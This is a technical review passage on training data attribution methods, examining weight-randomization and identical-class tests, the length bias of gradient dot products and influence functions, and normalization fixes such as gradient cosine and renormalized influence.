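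Dot products can also make the scores agree because they increase with vector length. If activations are never negative, as with ReLUs, a training example with very large activations will score high for almost any test input. Random layers roughly preserve lengths as well as angles, so both networks may be ranking the Vehicle examples by the size of their raw measurements. This would explain the correlation of 0.97. The last-layer figure of 0.85 is less stable, with a standard deviation of 0.33.

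A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a method ignores the weights. As in Yona and Greenfeld's objection to the saliency test, the trained and random networks can agree because both respond to the same real similarity. The failure still matters to users, who could have got a similar ranking from an untrained network or without any network. Correlating the trained network's ranking with the input-similarity ranking is a direct check for this. *GNN-VIEW* does something similar for its saliency maps, correlating each one with the model's input.

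An attribution ranking can still be useful even if it agrees with one from a random network. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) obtained informative TRAK scores from randomly initialised models.

### Which label to use with the random network

Gradient methods use the test input's label, unlike representation methods, and a random network will usually predict a different class from the trained one. A researcher can use the trained network's prediction for both rankings or let the random network use its own. Hanawa and colleagues attach the trained network's prediction to the test input and then define the random network's ranking in the same way, so they seem to have used the trained network's label for both. But their numbers are hard to reconcile with this reading, as the case of logistic regression shows.

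For logistic regression, the gradient dot product equals ⟨r, r′⟩ × ⟨x, x′⟩, where x and x′ are the two inputs and r and r′ are their *residuals*. A residual is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. A newly initialised model with ten classes gives each a probability of about 0.1, so the residual for a test photograph labelled "cat" is about −0.9 for cat and 0.1 for each of the other classes. Its dot product with the residual of a training cat is 0.90, and with that of a training dog it is −0.10. If pixel values are never negative, ⟨x, x′⟩ is never negative, so all the training cats rank above all the other photographs even though the weights are random.

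A trained model that predicts "cat" also tends to rank cats highest. If both rankings put the same class on top but are otherwise unrelated, their Spearman correlation is 3q(1 − q), where q is that class's share of the training set. This is 0.27 for ten equal classes and 0.56 for four. Real rankings don't separate the classes so cleanly, but keeping the label should still produce clearly positive correlations. The reported correlations for gradient cosine with logistic regression are −0.03 on MNIST (ten classes) and 0.04 on AGNews (four classes).

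If the random model instead uses its own prediction, "truck", trucks rise to the top of its ranking while cats stay at the top of the trained model's, and the correlation becomes −3q², or −0.03 with ten classes. If the two predictions match only by chance, in a share q of cases, the positive and negative correlations average to exactly zero. The published values fit this procedure better, although another implementation detail could also be responsible.

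The weight-randomization test is much easier to pass if the random network's ranking uses its own predicted label instead of the trained network's. Consider a score that uses the network only to predict the test input's label, then assigns 1 to every training example with that label and 0 to all the others. If both rankings use the trained network's prediction, they are identical, and the method fails with a correlation of 1. If the random network uses its own predictions and these match the trained network's only by chance, the average correlation is zero and the method passes. A near-zero correlation for a gradient method could therefore come from the new label as much as from the new weights. Reporting results with both labels would separate the two effects.

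### The version in quanda

The quanda toolkit includes the weight-randomization test as a metric and averages the Spearman correlation over the test set. Bareeva and colleagues describe a lower correlation as better, which taken literally would make a complete reversal of the ranking the best result. The current quanda documentation corrects this. The metric ranges from −1 to 1, and values closer to 0 are better.

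The code example in quanda's *Quickstart* uses the trained model's predictions as labels. It passes them to the metric with the test inputs and the original scores, but no other labels, so the metric presumably uses the same ones for the randomized model. If so, gradient methods may well have higher correlations in quanda than in Hanawa and colleagues' table, even on the same data. The example also sets a single random seed. Correlations for some methods on Vehicle and Segment varied widely between runs, so one random network may not be enough on small datasets.

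The documentation lists four ready-made benchmarks for the metric: LeNet on MNIST, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 on the animal photographs of AWA2, and the language model BERT on QNLI, a set of question-and-sentence pairs. All four networks are larger than most in the 2020 study, but the documentation gives no scores for them. Bareeva and colleagues' own experiment, with a ResNet-18 on small ImageNet photographs, covers five metrics but not this one. The experiment includes a baseline that assigns random scores, which would be worth adding to the weight-randomization test.

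## Informative attributions from networks that were never trained

Rankings from untrained networks can contain information about what training will do. So if a method's ranking changes in the weight-randomization test, that doesn't prove the method is picking up what the trained network learned.

The main evidence comes from *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, by Shiyuan Zhang, Junwei Deng, Juhan Bae and Jiaqi Ma. It is about attribution for people who can't access a trained model or lack the resources to train one. In the most extreme case, the researchers computed attribution scores on randomly initialised networks and checked them against the behaviour of trained ones.

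### Scores from random weights

They used logistic regression and a three-layer network on MNIST, and ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10. They tried influence functions, TracIn, representer points and TRAK on each. They ran TracIn with a single checkpoint, which makes it a gradient dot product. They computed the LDS from models trained on 50 random halves of 5,000 training examples.

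TRAK's LDS was clearly above zero, and it rose as the researchers averaged over more random networks. Influence functions and TracIn also scored above zero but lower than TRAK, possibly because they do worse on trained networks too. Representer points scored close to chance.

The researchers also ran a deletion test. They trained the three-layer network on 500 images. Then, for each of 100 correctly classified test images, they removed the highest-scoring training images and retrained the network to see whether the prediction flipped. With scores from untrained networks, all four methods beat random removal, even representer points. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with ten classes there are only about 50 training images per class, so removing almost any images of the test image's class should flip the prediction sooner than removing random ones.

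In a third test, they flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 1,000 examples and ranked the examples by the score each one gets for itself. They measured the AUC, the probability that a mislabelled example ranks above a correctly labelled one, which is 0.5 by chance. TRAK, influence functions and TracIn all exceeded 0.5. It is clear how TRAK can do this without training, because it gives an example a high score for itself if the example's gradient is unusual among the training gradients, and an image of an 8 labelled "3" is an unusual combination of input and label in any network.

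The gradient dot product has no such mechanism. An example's score for itself is the squared length of its own gradient, and random weights contain no information about which labels are correct. The score's AUC for detecting wrong labels should therefore be 0.5 when averaged over many random networks. With 100 wrong labels and 900 right ones, chance gives a standard deviation of about 0.03, so an AUC slightly above 0.5 from one random network could be luck.

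### GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning

The language-model experiment in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* starts from a pretrained GPT-2 instead of random weights. The researchers computed TRAK scores before and after fine-tuning the model on WikiText-2, with 4,656 training texts and 481 test texts, and tested both sets of scores on fine-tuned models. The LDS was 0.1821 for the scores computed before fine-tuning and 0.1613 for those computed after.

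Fine-tuning brought no visible improvement in this experiment, but the result doesn't show that it made the scores worse. The paper gives no error bars, and in another of its experiments, fine-tuned GPT-2 reached 0.1689. Averaging over 481 test texts also removes less noise than it seems to, because all the texts share the same retrained models and so have correlated errors, as Vary and colleagues point out.

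The two sets of scores were about equally good for choosing training data. For each set, the researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-2 on the 60% of training texts with the highest scores. Both selections led to a lower loss on the evaluation texts than a random 60% did, and the two loss curves were similar.

Both LDS values are low, however. In a similar experiment with GPT-2 and WikiText, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, measured four other methods:

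| Method | How it works | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through the whole training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Approximates this with a few training segments | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function with an approximate Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Influence function on compressed gradients | 0.184 |

Vary and colleagues got 0.464 with EK-FAC by averaging over ten models. Seed noise explains little of TRAK's low values. Training only one model per subset lowers a correlation by about 15%, according to Vary and colleagues' formula and their noise estimate for WikiText-2, and would affect both of TRAK's scores alike. Fine-tuning may well have changed which examples matter in ways that a better method would detect.

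### Why untrained gradients carry information

As the logistic regression example showed, gradient dot products are larger between similar inputs with the same label, even when the weights are random. Almost any training procedure will use the same similarities.

A deep network's architecture also matters, because it determines how much a weight change made for one example affects the output for another. The neural tangent kernel is the matrix of dot products between the gradients of the network's outputs. For very wide networks trained with a small learning rate, this kernel doesn't depend on the initial random weights and stays the same from initialization to the end of training, as *Training-Free Neural Active Learning with Initialization-Robustness Guarantees* (2023) explains. *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model* (2023) uses such a kernel, for a wide two-layer network, to value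 training examples without training the network.

Real networks have limited width, and their kernels change during training. A single random network therefore gives only a noisy version of the wide-network kernel, which would explain why TRAK improves with more random networks.

TRAK's lead over the dot product probably comes from its reweighting matrix, which discounts gradient directions that many training examples share. Park and colleagues found that removing this matrix cut the LDS from 0.499 to 0.056 on trained cat-and-dog classifiers. The matrix can be computed just as easily on a random network. TRAK also gives more weight to training examples that the model is unsure about. This step needs a trained network, because an untrained one is about equally unsure about all of them. Removing this step lowered the LDS on trained networks to 0.391.

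*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* provides more direct evidence for the role of architecture. It also used various trained networks as stand-ins for the target, a ResNet-9. Another ResNet-9 reached an LDS of 0.32, and a deeper version of it reached 0.28. ResNet-18, which is about as large as the deeper version but has a different layout, reached only 0.10. Training the stand-in ResNet-9 to imitate the target's outputs raised its LDS only from 0.324 to 0.332.

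Some of the information is in the inputs alone. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three language models for individual dimensions that detect particular concepts. Detection scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights, where chance is 0.5. The paper attributes the random-weight models' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers.

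*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a method that traces generated images to training images without using any model parameters. The method gives the same scores for every model trained on the same data, so it must fail the weight-randomization test with a correlation of 1. Yet its scores performed well across several architectures and training set-ups. The paper takes this as a sign that much of the relationship between training data and outputs is common to all of them.

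### Changed scores and better scores

If the scores from an untrained network are informative, a method can pass the weight-randomization test without training having made its scores any better. Suppose two sets of predictions have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the real outputs. Their correlation with each other must then lie in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

GPT-2's two sets of predictions have correlations of 0.1821 and 0.1613 with the real outputs, so their correlation with each other can be anywhere in 0.029 ± 0.970, or from −0.94 to almost 1. The range is this wide because a correlation is the cosine of an angle. Each set of predictions is about 80° away from the real outputs, so the two sets can be up to about 160° apart. If they have nothing in common except what each shares with the real outputs, their correlation is the product of the first two, about 0.03, which Hanawa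 and colleagues would count as a clear pass.

The LDS compares predictions for random subsets, while the randomization test compares scores for single examples. But for subsets of a fixed size, the Pearson correlation between two methods' subset predictions equals the Pearson correlation between their scores. The corresponding rank correlations are only approximately equal.

Two sets of attribution scores can both be fairly accurate and still be uncorrelated with each other. Suppose the real effect of each training text is the sum of two independent parts of equal variance, one from its topic and one from its style. A method that measures only the topic part has a correlation of 0.71 with the real effects, and so does a method that measures only the style part, but the two methods' scores have zero correlation with each other. If two sets of scores each have a correlation above 0.71 with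 the real effects, they must be positively correlated with each other. If each has a correlation of 0.9 with the real effects, their correlation with each other is at least 0.62.

An accurate method could fail the weight-randomization test. If its scores were 90% correlated with the real effects on both trained and untrained networks, its two rankings would have to agree, which would look like a failure. GPT-2's scores are far too inaccurate for this to matter.

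A high correlation doesn't rule out improvement either. Two sets of scores with LDS values of 0.3 and 0.6 can have a correlation as high as 0.94. To find out whether training improved the scores, one has to check both sets against retrained models. Park and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with TRAK scores from networks at different stages of training. The scores improved with training, as the LDS rose from 0.100 after one pass through the data to 0.204 after five, 0.265 after ten and 0.308 after 25.

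### Scores from early checkpoints

In recent work on choosing fine-tuning data, two methods produce different rankings that are about equally useful. LESS, a popular method, scores candidate examples by how well their gradients align with those of a few examples from the target task. It first trains the model briefly on a sample of the data and takes gradients at four checkpoints. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) skips this warm-up and uses only the output layer's gradients from the original pretrained model.

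For Llama-2-7B, each method chose 5,000 examples from about 197,000. The reported overlap works out to about 360 examples, while two random selections would share about 130. Across four models and five tasks, training on the two methods' selections still gave benchmark scores that differed by only 1.3 points on average, seemingly because different examples can push the weights in similar directions. Gradients on batches from the two methods' selections were clearly aligned, while gradients on random batches had almost no alignment with those from LESS.

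This only weakly supports using untrained checkpoints. The two methods differ in the layers they use as well as in the warm-up, and random selection was only 2.6 points away from LESSER on average, so the benchmarks aren't very sensitive to the choice of data.

Rankings can become quite stable after the first part of training. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026) reused training gradients from 40 steps earlier in a warm-up run and compared the ranking with a fully recomputed one. The rank correlations were between 0.952 and 0.991, but the old gradients missed 10% to 22% of the examples in the recomputed top tenth. The paper treats intervals that begin earlier in the run as unstable.

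*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found a similar pattern over a much longer run. It scores examples by their contribution towards the final weights of Pythia-1.4B, a language model trained for 143,000 steps. Replacing the final weights with those from step 140,000 hardly changed the ranking (correlation 0.997), but using weights from much earlier steps changed it markedly.

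Rankings from different stages can also differ because the examples' actual effects change during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), briefly removing a dog example around step 3,000 made it harder for the model to learn about cats, while removing it around step 6,000 helped. The estimated influence changed sign in the same way, so the early and late scores were each accurate for their stage of training.

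*MathaMAGICal* (2026) measured this kind of accuracy directly on a model with 86 million parameters. Its attributions for short stretches of training before, during and after the model acquired a capability had an LDS between 0.61 and 0.93 against retraining over the same stretches. For the full run, the LDS was 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. Those values are close to GPT-2's, but with only 12 subsets per seed, neither was distinguishable from zero.

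### One model or the whole training procedure

The GPT-2 paper notes a limit of its main measure, the LDS. Because the LDS relies on many retrained models, it evaluates the scores as an account of the training procedure and doesn't test whether they explain one particular trained network. The paper notes that TracIn and some other methods aim to explain a single training run, and it calls for measures designed for that purpose.

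Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, distinguish three things that can be attributed to training data: a training algorithm, one run of it, or the final model alone. For the final model, they propose training it a little further with and without a given example, comparing the outputs, and averaging over random seeds. Gradient dot products and cosines sometimes predicted the results well at first, but became less accurate as this further training continued. The accuracy of influence functions was more stable, but never reached the highest accuracy of the simpler methods.

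This distinction removes much of the apparent conflict with the weight-randomization test. Scores from an untrained network can be informative about what a training procedure usually does with the data. But suppose two networks trained from different seeds both call the same photograph a cat, one because of its ears and the other because of the sofa behind it. An untrained network gives the same scores for both predictions, so those scores can't explain the difference. Anyone explaining a particular network still has good reason to require scores that depend on its weights.

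For a fine-tuned model, the pretrained checkpoint is often a better comparison than random weights. Randomizing the weights erases both pretraining and fine-tuning, so a changed ranking doesn't show which of the two the scores depend on. Comparing with the pretrained checkpoint isolates the effect of fine-tuning, and computing the LDS for both models shows whether fine-tuning improved the attributions.

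## Matching the class: why influence functions and gradient dot products fail

Suppose a model predicts class ŷ for a test input x, and a method ranks the training examples by their scores R((x, ŷ), z′), from highest to lowest. Let y₁, y₂, … be the labels in that order. The method passes the identical class test on x if y₁ = ŷ. Because users may want several precedents, Hanawa and colleagues add a top-k version that requires y₁ = y₂ = … = y_k = ŷ, and they report results for k = 10. The success rate is again the share of test inputs on which the method passes.

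With C equally common classes, a method that picks training examples at random has an expected success rate of 1/C, or 0.10 for ten classes and 0.25 for four. On the top-10 version, its rate is about (1/C)¹⁰, or one in ten billion for ten classes. A method that returns the same training example for every test input also scores about 1/C if the model predicts each class equally often, so a score near 1/C doesn't necessarily mean the method picks at random.

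### The success rates

The table shows six methods, with their averages and results for four of the 13 dataset-model pairs.

| Method | Average | MNIST, convolutional network | CIFAR-10, small network | Segment, three-layer network | TREC, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Last-layer cosine | 0.888 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.97 | – |
| Relative influence function | 0.779 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
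| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Fisher kernel | 0.226 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| *Chance, 1/C* | *about 0.16* | *0.10* | *0.10* | *0.14* | *0.17* |

The Fisher kernel does barely better than chance. The influence function's scores vary widely, from 0.09 on the MNIST network to 0.86 on TREC with logistic regression. It averages 0.53 with logistic regression and 0.21 with neural networks, but even with logistic regression it scores only 0.09 on CIFAR-10.

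The top-10 version separates the methods further. Gradient cosine scores between 0.84 and 1.00 on every pair. Last-layer cosine falls from 0.78 to 0.33 on the small CIFAR-10 network, and the gradient dot product falls from 0.30 to 0.00 on the MNIST network. The influence function scores 0.00 on seven of its 12 pairs and never more than 0.24.

In one of the paper's examples, a recurrent network correctly classified a headline about John Kerry's lead in a California poll as "World". Gradient cosine returned another headline about a Bush–Kerry poll, also labelled "World". The influence function returned a sports headline about the death of a Greek judoka, and the Fisher kernel returned a business headline about Linux.

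### How a long vector wins

The influence function, the Fisher kernel and the gradient dot product can all be written as a dot product ⟨φ(z), φ(z′)⟩, where z is the test example and z′ is a training example. The vector φ(z) is the loss gradient g(z) for the gradient dot product, H^(−1/2)g(z) for the influence function, and F^(−1/2)g(z) for the Fisher kernel. A dot product is the cosine times both lengths, and ‖φ(z)‖ is the same for every training example, so the ranking depends only on ‖φ(z′)‖ × cos(φ(z), φ(z′)).

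Suppose the test vector has length 1. A training cat whose vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the test vector scores 0.9. A training truck whose vector has length 50 and a cosine of 0.05 scores 2.5, so it ranks above the cat even though its vector is almost perpendicular to the test vector. At that length, the truck would outrank the cat with any cosine above 0.018.

Hanawa and colleagues state a sufficient condition for this kind of failure. An undesirable example j beats a desirable example i whenever

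‖φ(z′ᵢ)‖ < ‖φ(z′ⱼ)‖ × cos(φ(z), φ(z′ⱼ)).

The cosine for i doesn't appear because it can't exceed 1. In the example, 1 is less than 2.5, so the truck would score higher than even a cat whose vector pointed in exactly the same direction as the test vector.

On the small CIFAR-10 network, the influence function, the Fisher kernel and the gradient dot product selected only training examples with very long vectors, which were rare. They chose the same few photographs for many test images, regardless of class, which explains how a method can score about 1/C without being random.

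Dot products can fail this way even without gradients. On Segment, the dot product of last-layer activations scores 0.17, while their cosine scores 0.97. But the last-layer dot product does slightly better than the cosine on TREC (0.93 against 0.89) and AGNews (0.89 against 0.85). Vector length does harm only if it varies a lot between examples and has little to do with the predicted class.

### Which examples have long gradients

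By the chain rule, a loss gradient combines how the loss changes with the model's outputs and how those outputs change with the weights. For a classifier trained with the usual log loss, the first part is the residual, which is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the residual has a length of about 0.01. If a photograph is mislabelled, or so odd that the model gives its label a probability of only 0.01, the length is at least about 1. In logistic regression, the gradient's length is the residual's length times the input's length, so if the two inputs are equally long, the second example's gradient is about 100 times as long as the first's.

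*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) proves a general version for models with a single output. If the loss is strictly convex, twice differentiable, and either symmetric around zero or always decreasing, a lower loss always means a smaller derivative with respect to the output. This relationship is not exact with several classes. With ten, two examples with the same loss can have residuals that differ in length by up to about a third, depending on how the model spreads the remaining probability. The theorem also leaves out the second part of the gradient, which can be large for an unusual input even if its loss is moderate.

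This suggests that the gradient dot product should do worst on models that fit their data well, because all but a few training examples then have gradients near zero. The results mostly fit this prediction. The method's three lowest scores, 0.26 to 0.30, are on networks with test accuracies of 89% to 98%. On AGNews and Vehicle, where accuracy is 77% to 80%, it scores between 0.76 and 1.00. Logistic regression on MNIST is an exception, with 92% accuracy and a score of 0.87.

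### Dividing by the length

If length causes the failure, removing it should repair the methods. Hanawa and colleagues tried this by replacing each dot product with a cosine.

| Method | MNIST network, dot product → cosine | CIFAR-10 small network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.30 → 0.99 | 0.71 → 0.99 | 0.70 → 1.00 |
| Fisher kernel | 0.10 → 0.92 | 0.20 → 0.93 | 0.23 → 0.96 |
| Influence function | 0.09 → 0.82 | 0.10 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.78 |

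The cosine version of the influence function is the relative influence function. Another alternative is the negative squared distance, which penalises long vectors, whereas cosine ignores their length. In the earlier example, it gives −0.2 for the cat and −2,496 for the truck. On the small CIFAR-10 network, negative squared distance scores 0.99 for gradients, 0.82 for the Fisher kernel and 0.14 for the influence function.

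The repair works well for two of the three methods, and on most datasets for the third, the influence function. On CIFAR-10 it hardly helps the influence function, either with the small network or with logistic regression, where the score rises from 0.09 to 0.13. Because the cosine ignores length, something other than length must be causing these low scores.

### The inverse Hessian as a second cause

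The remaining difference between relative influence and gradient cosine is the inverse Hessian, which changes the direction of each gradient. Errors in estimating the Hessian matter most in directions where the loss has little curvature. If the true curvature in a direction is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.0001, that direction gets ten times too much weight. To limit this, researchers usually add a damping constant λ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian before inverting it.

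The loss of a deep network can also curve downwards in some directions, so Wei and colleagues require λ to be large enough to cancel the most negative curvature. They derive a more general formula for models that haven't reached a minimum. Compared with the standard formula, it has an additional term, which depends on how far the weights would still move if training continued.

None of this explains the low score with logistic regression, whose loss is convex. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* describes influence functions as generally accurate for linear models. Koh and Liang's harmful sevens showed that accurate influence scores don't have to match the class. Accurate influence functions could therefore, in principle, score 0.09 on this test.

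However, the results for logistic regression suggest a numerical problem. The second derivatives of this model's loss don't depend on the label, so the Hessian and the Fisher information matrix are equal. The influence function and the Fisher kernel should therefore produce the same ranking and success rate. In Hanawa and colleagues' results on TREC, the influence function scores 0.86 and the Fisher kernel scores 0.24. On CIFAR-10, their cosine versions score 0.13 and 0.99, respectively. At least one of the two calculations must depart from its definition. Possible reasons are damping, an inexact inverse, or the common shortcut of computing the Fisher matrix from the observed labels instead of the model's predicted probabilities.

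For a neural network the two matrices differ, so the same check isn't available. But the gap on the small CIFAR-10 network, 0.12 against 0.93, looks much like the gap for logistic regression, so a poor approximation of the inverse Hessian is a plausible explanation for both. No experiment in the paper isolates this cause.

Damping also makes the scores hard to compare between papers. As λ grows, the damped inverse approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, so the influence function turns into the gradient dot product and relative influence turns into gradient cosine. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) calls gradient cosine the "no-curvature" limit of relative influence. In its experiments, influence functions gave disappointing results, which it links to their known tendency to select high-loss or atypical images, and removing the curvature gave more coherent explanations.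 On the small CIFAR-10 network, a large enough λ would raise relative influence from 0.12 to 0.99, so a success rate for such a method means little unless the paper also reports λ.

### RelatIF and renormalized influence

Before the class tests were introduced, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) observed in *RelatIF* that the training examples with the highest influence are often outliers or mislabelled, which makes them poor explanations. They argued that influence functions mix global influence, an example's effect on the model as a whole, with local influence on one prediction. Their method, relative influence, therefore looks for the example with the largest effect on the test point under a limit on its global effect.

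In the version that Hanawa and colleagues tested, the limit applies to the expected squared change in loss. As in the derivation of the influence function, giving z′ extra weight ε changes the loss on z by about ε⟨g(z), H⁻¹g(z′)⟩ in size. The expected squared change in loss is about ε²‖H^(−1/2)g(z′)‖², provided the Hessian and the Fisher matrix roughly agree. Under a fixed limit, an example that disturbs the whole model more gets a smaller ε. Its largest permitted effect on z is then proportional to

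⟨g(z), H⁻¹g(z′)⟩ / ‖H^(−1/2)g(z′)‖.

Dividing by the length of the test vector gives the cosine without changing the ranking. Limiting global influence and correcting for length therefore lead to the same formula.

Hammoudeh and Lowd reached a similar diagnosis while looking for malicious training data. They trained 30 networks to distinguish frogs from airplanes using 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, plus 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labeled "airplane". Without the added zeros, networks misclassified 47.5% of test zeros, about what guessing would give. With them, the networks classified every test zero as an airplane, so the 150 images together determined the prediction.

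None of the standard attribution methods Hammoudeh and Lowd tried, including influence functions, representer points and TracIn, consistently put the zeros among the five most influential examples. Influence functions even ranked frogs highest, which would also fail the identical class test. The methods failed because the networks quickly reached a much lower loss on the zeros than on the photographs, often by several orders of magnitude. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this a *low-loss penalty*. A group of similar examples can make each of its members easy to predict, so each has a small gradient and a low score, however much the group matters.

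Their remedy, *renormalized influence*, replaces every gradient in a method's formula with a vector of length 1 in the same direction. All the renormalized methods then consistently filled the top five with zeros. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the zeros ranked above the other images, rose by a factor of up to 25. Renormalized TracIn, which averages gradient cosines over checkpoints, did best. For influence functions, the correction takes less compute than RelatIF's but is less complete, because multiplying a gradient of length 1 by the inverse Hessian can still produce a long vector.

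Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested normalization by removing training data. For pairs of ordinary CIFAR-10 classes, they deleted the training images ranked highest for a test image, trained 20 models on the rest and counted how often the models misclassified the test image. On average, the renormalized methods did at least as well as the originals at every deletion size. This is stronger evidence than a class test because it measures an effect on the model rather than the plausibility of an example. But it measures the effect of groups of examples, not individual ones, and Hammoudeh and Lowd stress that large gradients do have large effects on a model. Whether preferring atypical examples is a mistake depends on what the scores are used for.

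Dividing by the whole gradient's length can still let a few weights dominate the attribution score. In one experiment, a network's first and last layers held 0.04% of the weights but contributed more than half the length of an attacked test image's gradient. Normalizing each layer separately gave the best results in most of the removal tests.

### Normalized gradients in language and music models

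Recent work on language models often normalizes gradients. LESS, the data-selection method from the previous section, compares gradients by cosine similarity. According to *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026), this prevents answer length from dominating the score through the gradient's norm. *Influcoder* (2026), which trains a small text encoder to imitate gradient-based rankings, uses cosine similarity for a similar reason and drops the inverse Hessian because estimating it can be unstable.

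The choice of gradient affects the results enough that *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) treats raw, normalized, Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted gradients as four separate methods. (Adam is a common training algorithm that rescales each weight's gradient.) Across seven language models and five tasks, methods in the same family represented similarities between documents in much the same way, but their rankings of the training data agreed only moderately.

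Normalization removes a gradient's length, but its direction can still reflect the type of answer rather than the content. Kim and colleagues rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, multiple choice and structured text, and compared the gradients by cosine similarity. After a correction for noise, the similarity was about 0.4 between different benchmarks with the same type of answer, and about zero within the same benchmark when the type of answer differed. The data LESS selected for a multiple-choice benchmark showed the same pattern, with single-letter answers appearing at 3.7 times their share of the pool.

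Normalization may also fail to stop the same examples from ranking high for every output. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, fine-tuned four music-generation models on 30,000 ten-second segments and scored every segment for each of 480 generated pieces. They calculated how much of the variation in the scores was common to all 480 pieces. For the gradient dot product, this share ranged from 11% to 40% across the models, compared with 0.2% for random scores. Gradient cosine, which normalizes the dot product, gave almost exactly the same shares.

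In these models, a segment's average score was barely correlated with the length of its gradient (rank correlations between −0.06 and 0.15 for the two methods). Some segments scored high across the generated pieces because their gradients pointed in a direction that the pieces' gradients shared. When the 480 output gradients were each scaled to length 1, their average had a length of 0.19 to 0.29, compared with about 0.05 for unrelated directions. All the segments last ten seconds, so their gradients may also vary less in length than those of a classifier's training images, and normalization would then have little to correct.

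Adjusting for curvature reduced the common share to 6–13% for LoGra, an influence function, and 2–4% for TRAK. Both methods discount directions that many training gradients share, LoGra through its approximate Hessian and TRAK through its reweighting matrix. A smaller share doesn't prove that the scores are better, because some of the common influence is real. When Han and colleagues removed the 3,000 segments with the highest average scores and fine-tuned the models again, the likelihood of the 480 pieces fell further than after removing 3,000 random segments.

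## A perfect class score from a classifier that is right 35% of the time

Gradient cosine scores at least 0.97 on the identical class test for every dataset and model. Its score of 1.00 for logistic regression on CIFAR-10 is suspiciously good, because the model that Hanawa and colleagues trained classified only 35% of test photographs correctly. The gradient dot product also scored 1.00 for this model. Both methods scored 1.00 on the top-10 version of the test too, so the ten highest-ranked training photographs almost always had the class that the model had predicted.

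A wrong prediction doesn't by itself cause a failure, because the test uses the predicted class. The model misclassified about 325 of the 500 test photographs in each run, and the two methods found training examples of the predicted class for practically all of them. They did so because the gradient formulas include the labels. The photographs themselves can't explain the result, since ranking them by the cosine of their raw pixels scores only 0.26.

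### How the label enters the gradient

Logistic regression has one weight vector per class. For an example with input x and label y, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight vector of class c is r_c x, where r is the example's residual. The full gradient therefore consists of one copy of the input per class, each multiplied by one entry of the residual. Adding up the products entry by entry gives the dot product used earlier, ⟨r, r′⟩ × ⟨x, x′⟩, and dividing by the lengths gives

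cos(g(z), g(z′)) = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′).

The first factor compares the labels and predicted probabilities, and the second compares the inputs. A residual is negative or zero at the example's own label and positive or zero everywhere else. If two examples share a label, their residuals have matching signs in every entry, so cos(r, r′) can't be negative. If the labels differ, the signs conflict at both labels, and the cosine can be negative. Hanawa and colleagues say this is why gradient cosine does so well on the class test.

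The formula also implies something stronger. Dividing a residual by 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the label, doesn't change its direction. The result has −1 at the label and positive numbers that add up to 1 at the other classes. These numbers, q, describe how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. The residual's direction therefore doesn't depend on how much probability the model gives the label. For two examples with the same label,

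cos(r, r′) = (1 + ⟨q, q′⟩) / √((1 + ‖q‖²)(1 + ‖q′‖²)).

For two examples with the same label, the cosine is always above 1/2, because ‖q‖² and ‖q′‖² are below 1. For two examples with different labels, it is always below 1/2, and it approaches 1/2 only if the model gives nearly all the remaining probability to the same third class in both cases. Ranking by residual cosine alone would therefore put every training example with the predicted label ahead of all the others, however bad the model is.

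The input factor can change this order. A frog with a residual cosine of 0.6 and an input cosine of 0.5 scores 0.30, while a truck with 0.4 and 0.9 scores 0.36. But the training set has about 500 photographs per class, and the test requires only one from the matching class to rank first.

The gradient dot product also depends on the residuals' lengths, so it can fail when a model fits most of its training data closely and a few outliers dominate the ranking. A model with 35% accuracy probably has long residuals on most training photographs, so a few outliers can't dominate, and the poor fit may help the method pass.

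The label enters the gradients of deep networks in the same way. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, write the gradient of any softmax classifier as J r, where J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs before the softmax and r is the residual. J doesn't depend on the label, so the label affects the gradient only through r. The label also affects influence functions only through r. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) points out that a training example has zero influence if the model fits it exactly, even if changing its label would change the model's predictions.

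### The same score before any training

If an untrained model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, the dot product of two residuals is 0.90 when the examples share a label and −0.10 when they don't, as in the earlier cat photograph example. Each residual's squared length is also 0.90, so the cosines are 1 and −1/9.

In a deep network, the gradient of the output layer has the same form as in logistic regression, with the last-layer activations in place of the input:

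cos(g(z), g(z′)) = cos(r, r′) × cos(h_last, h′_last).

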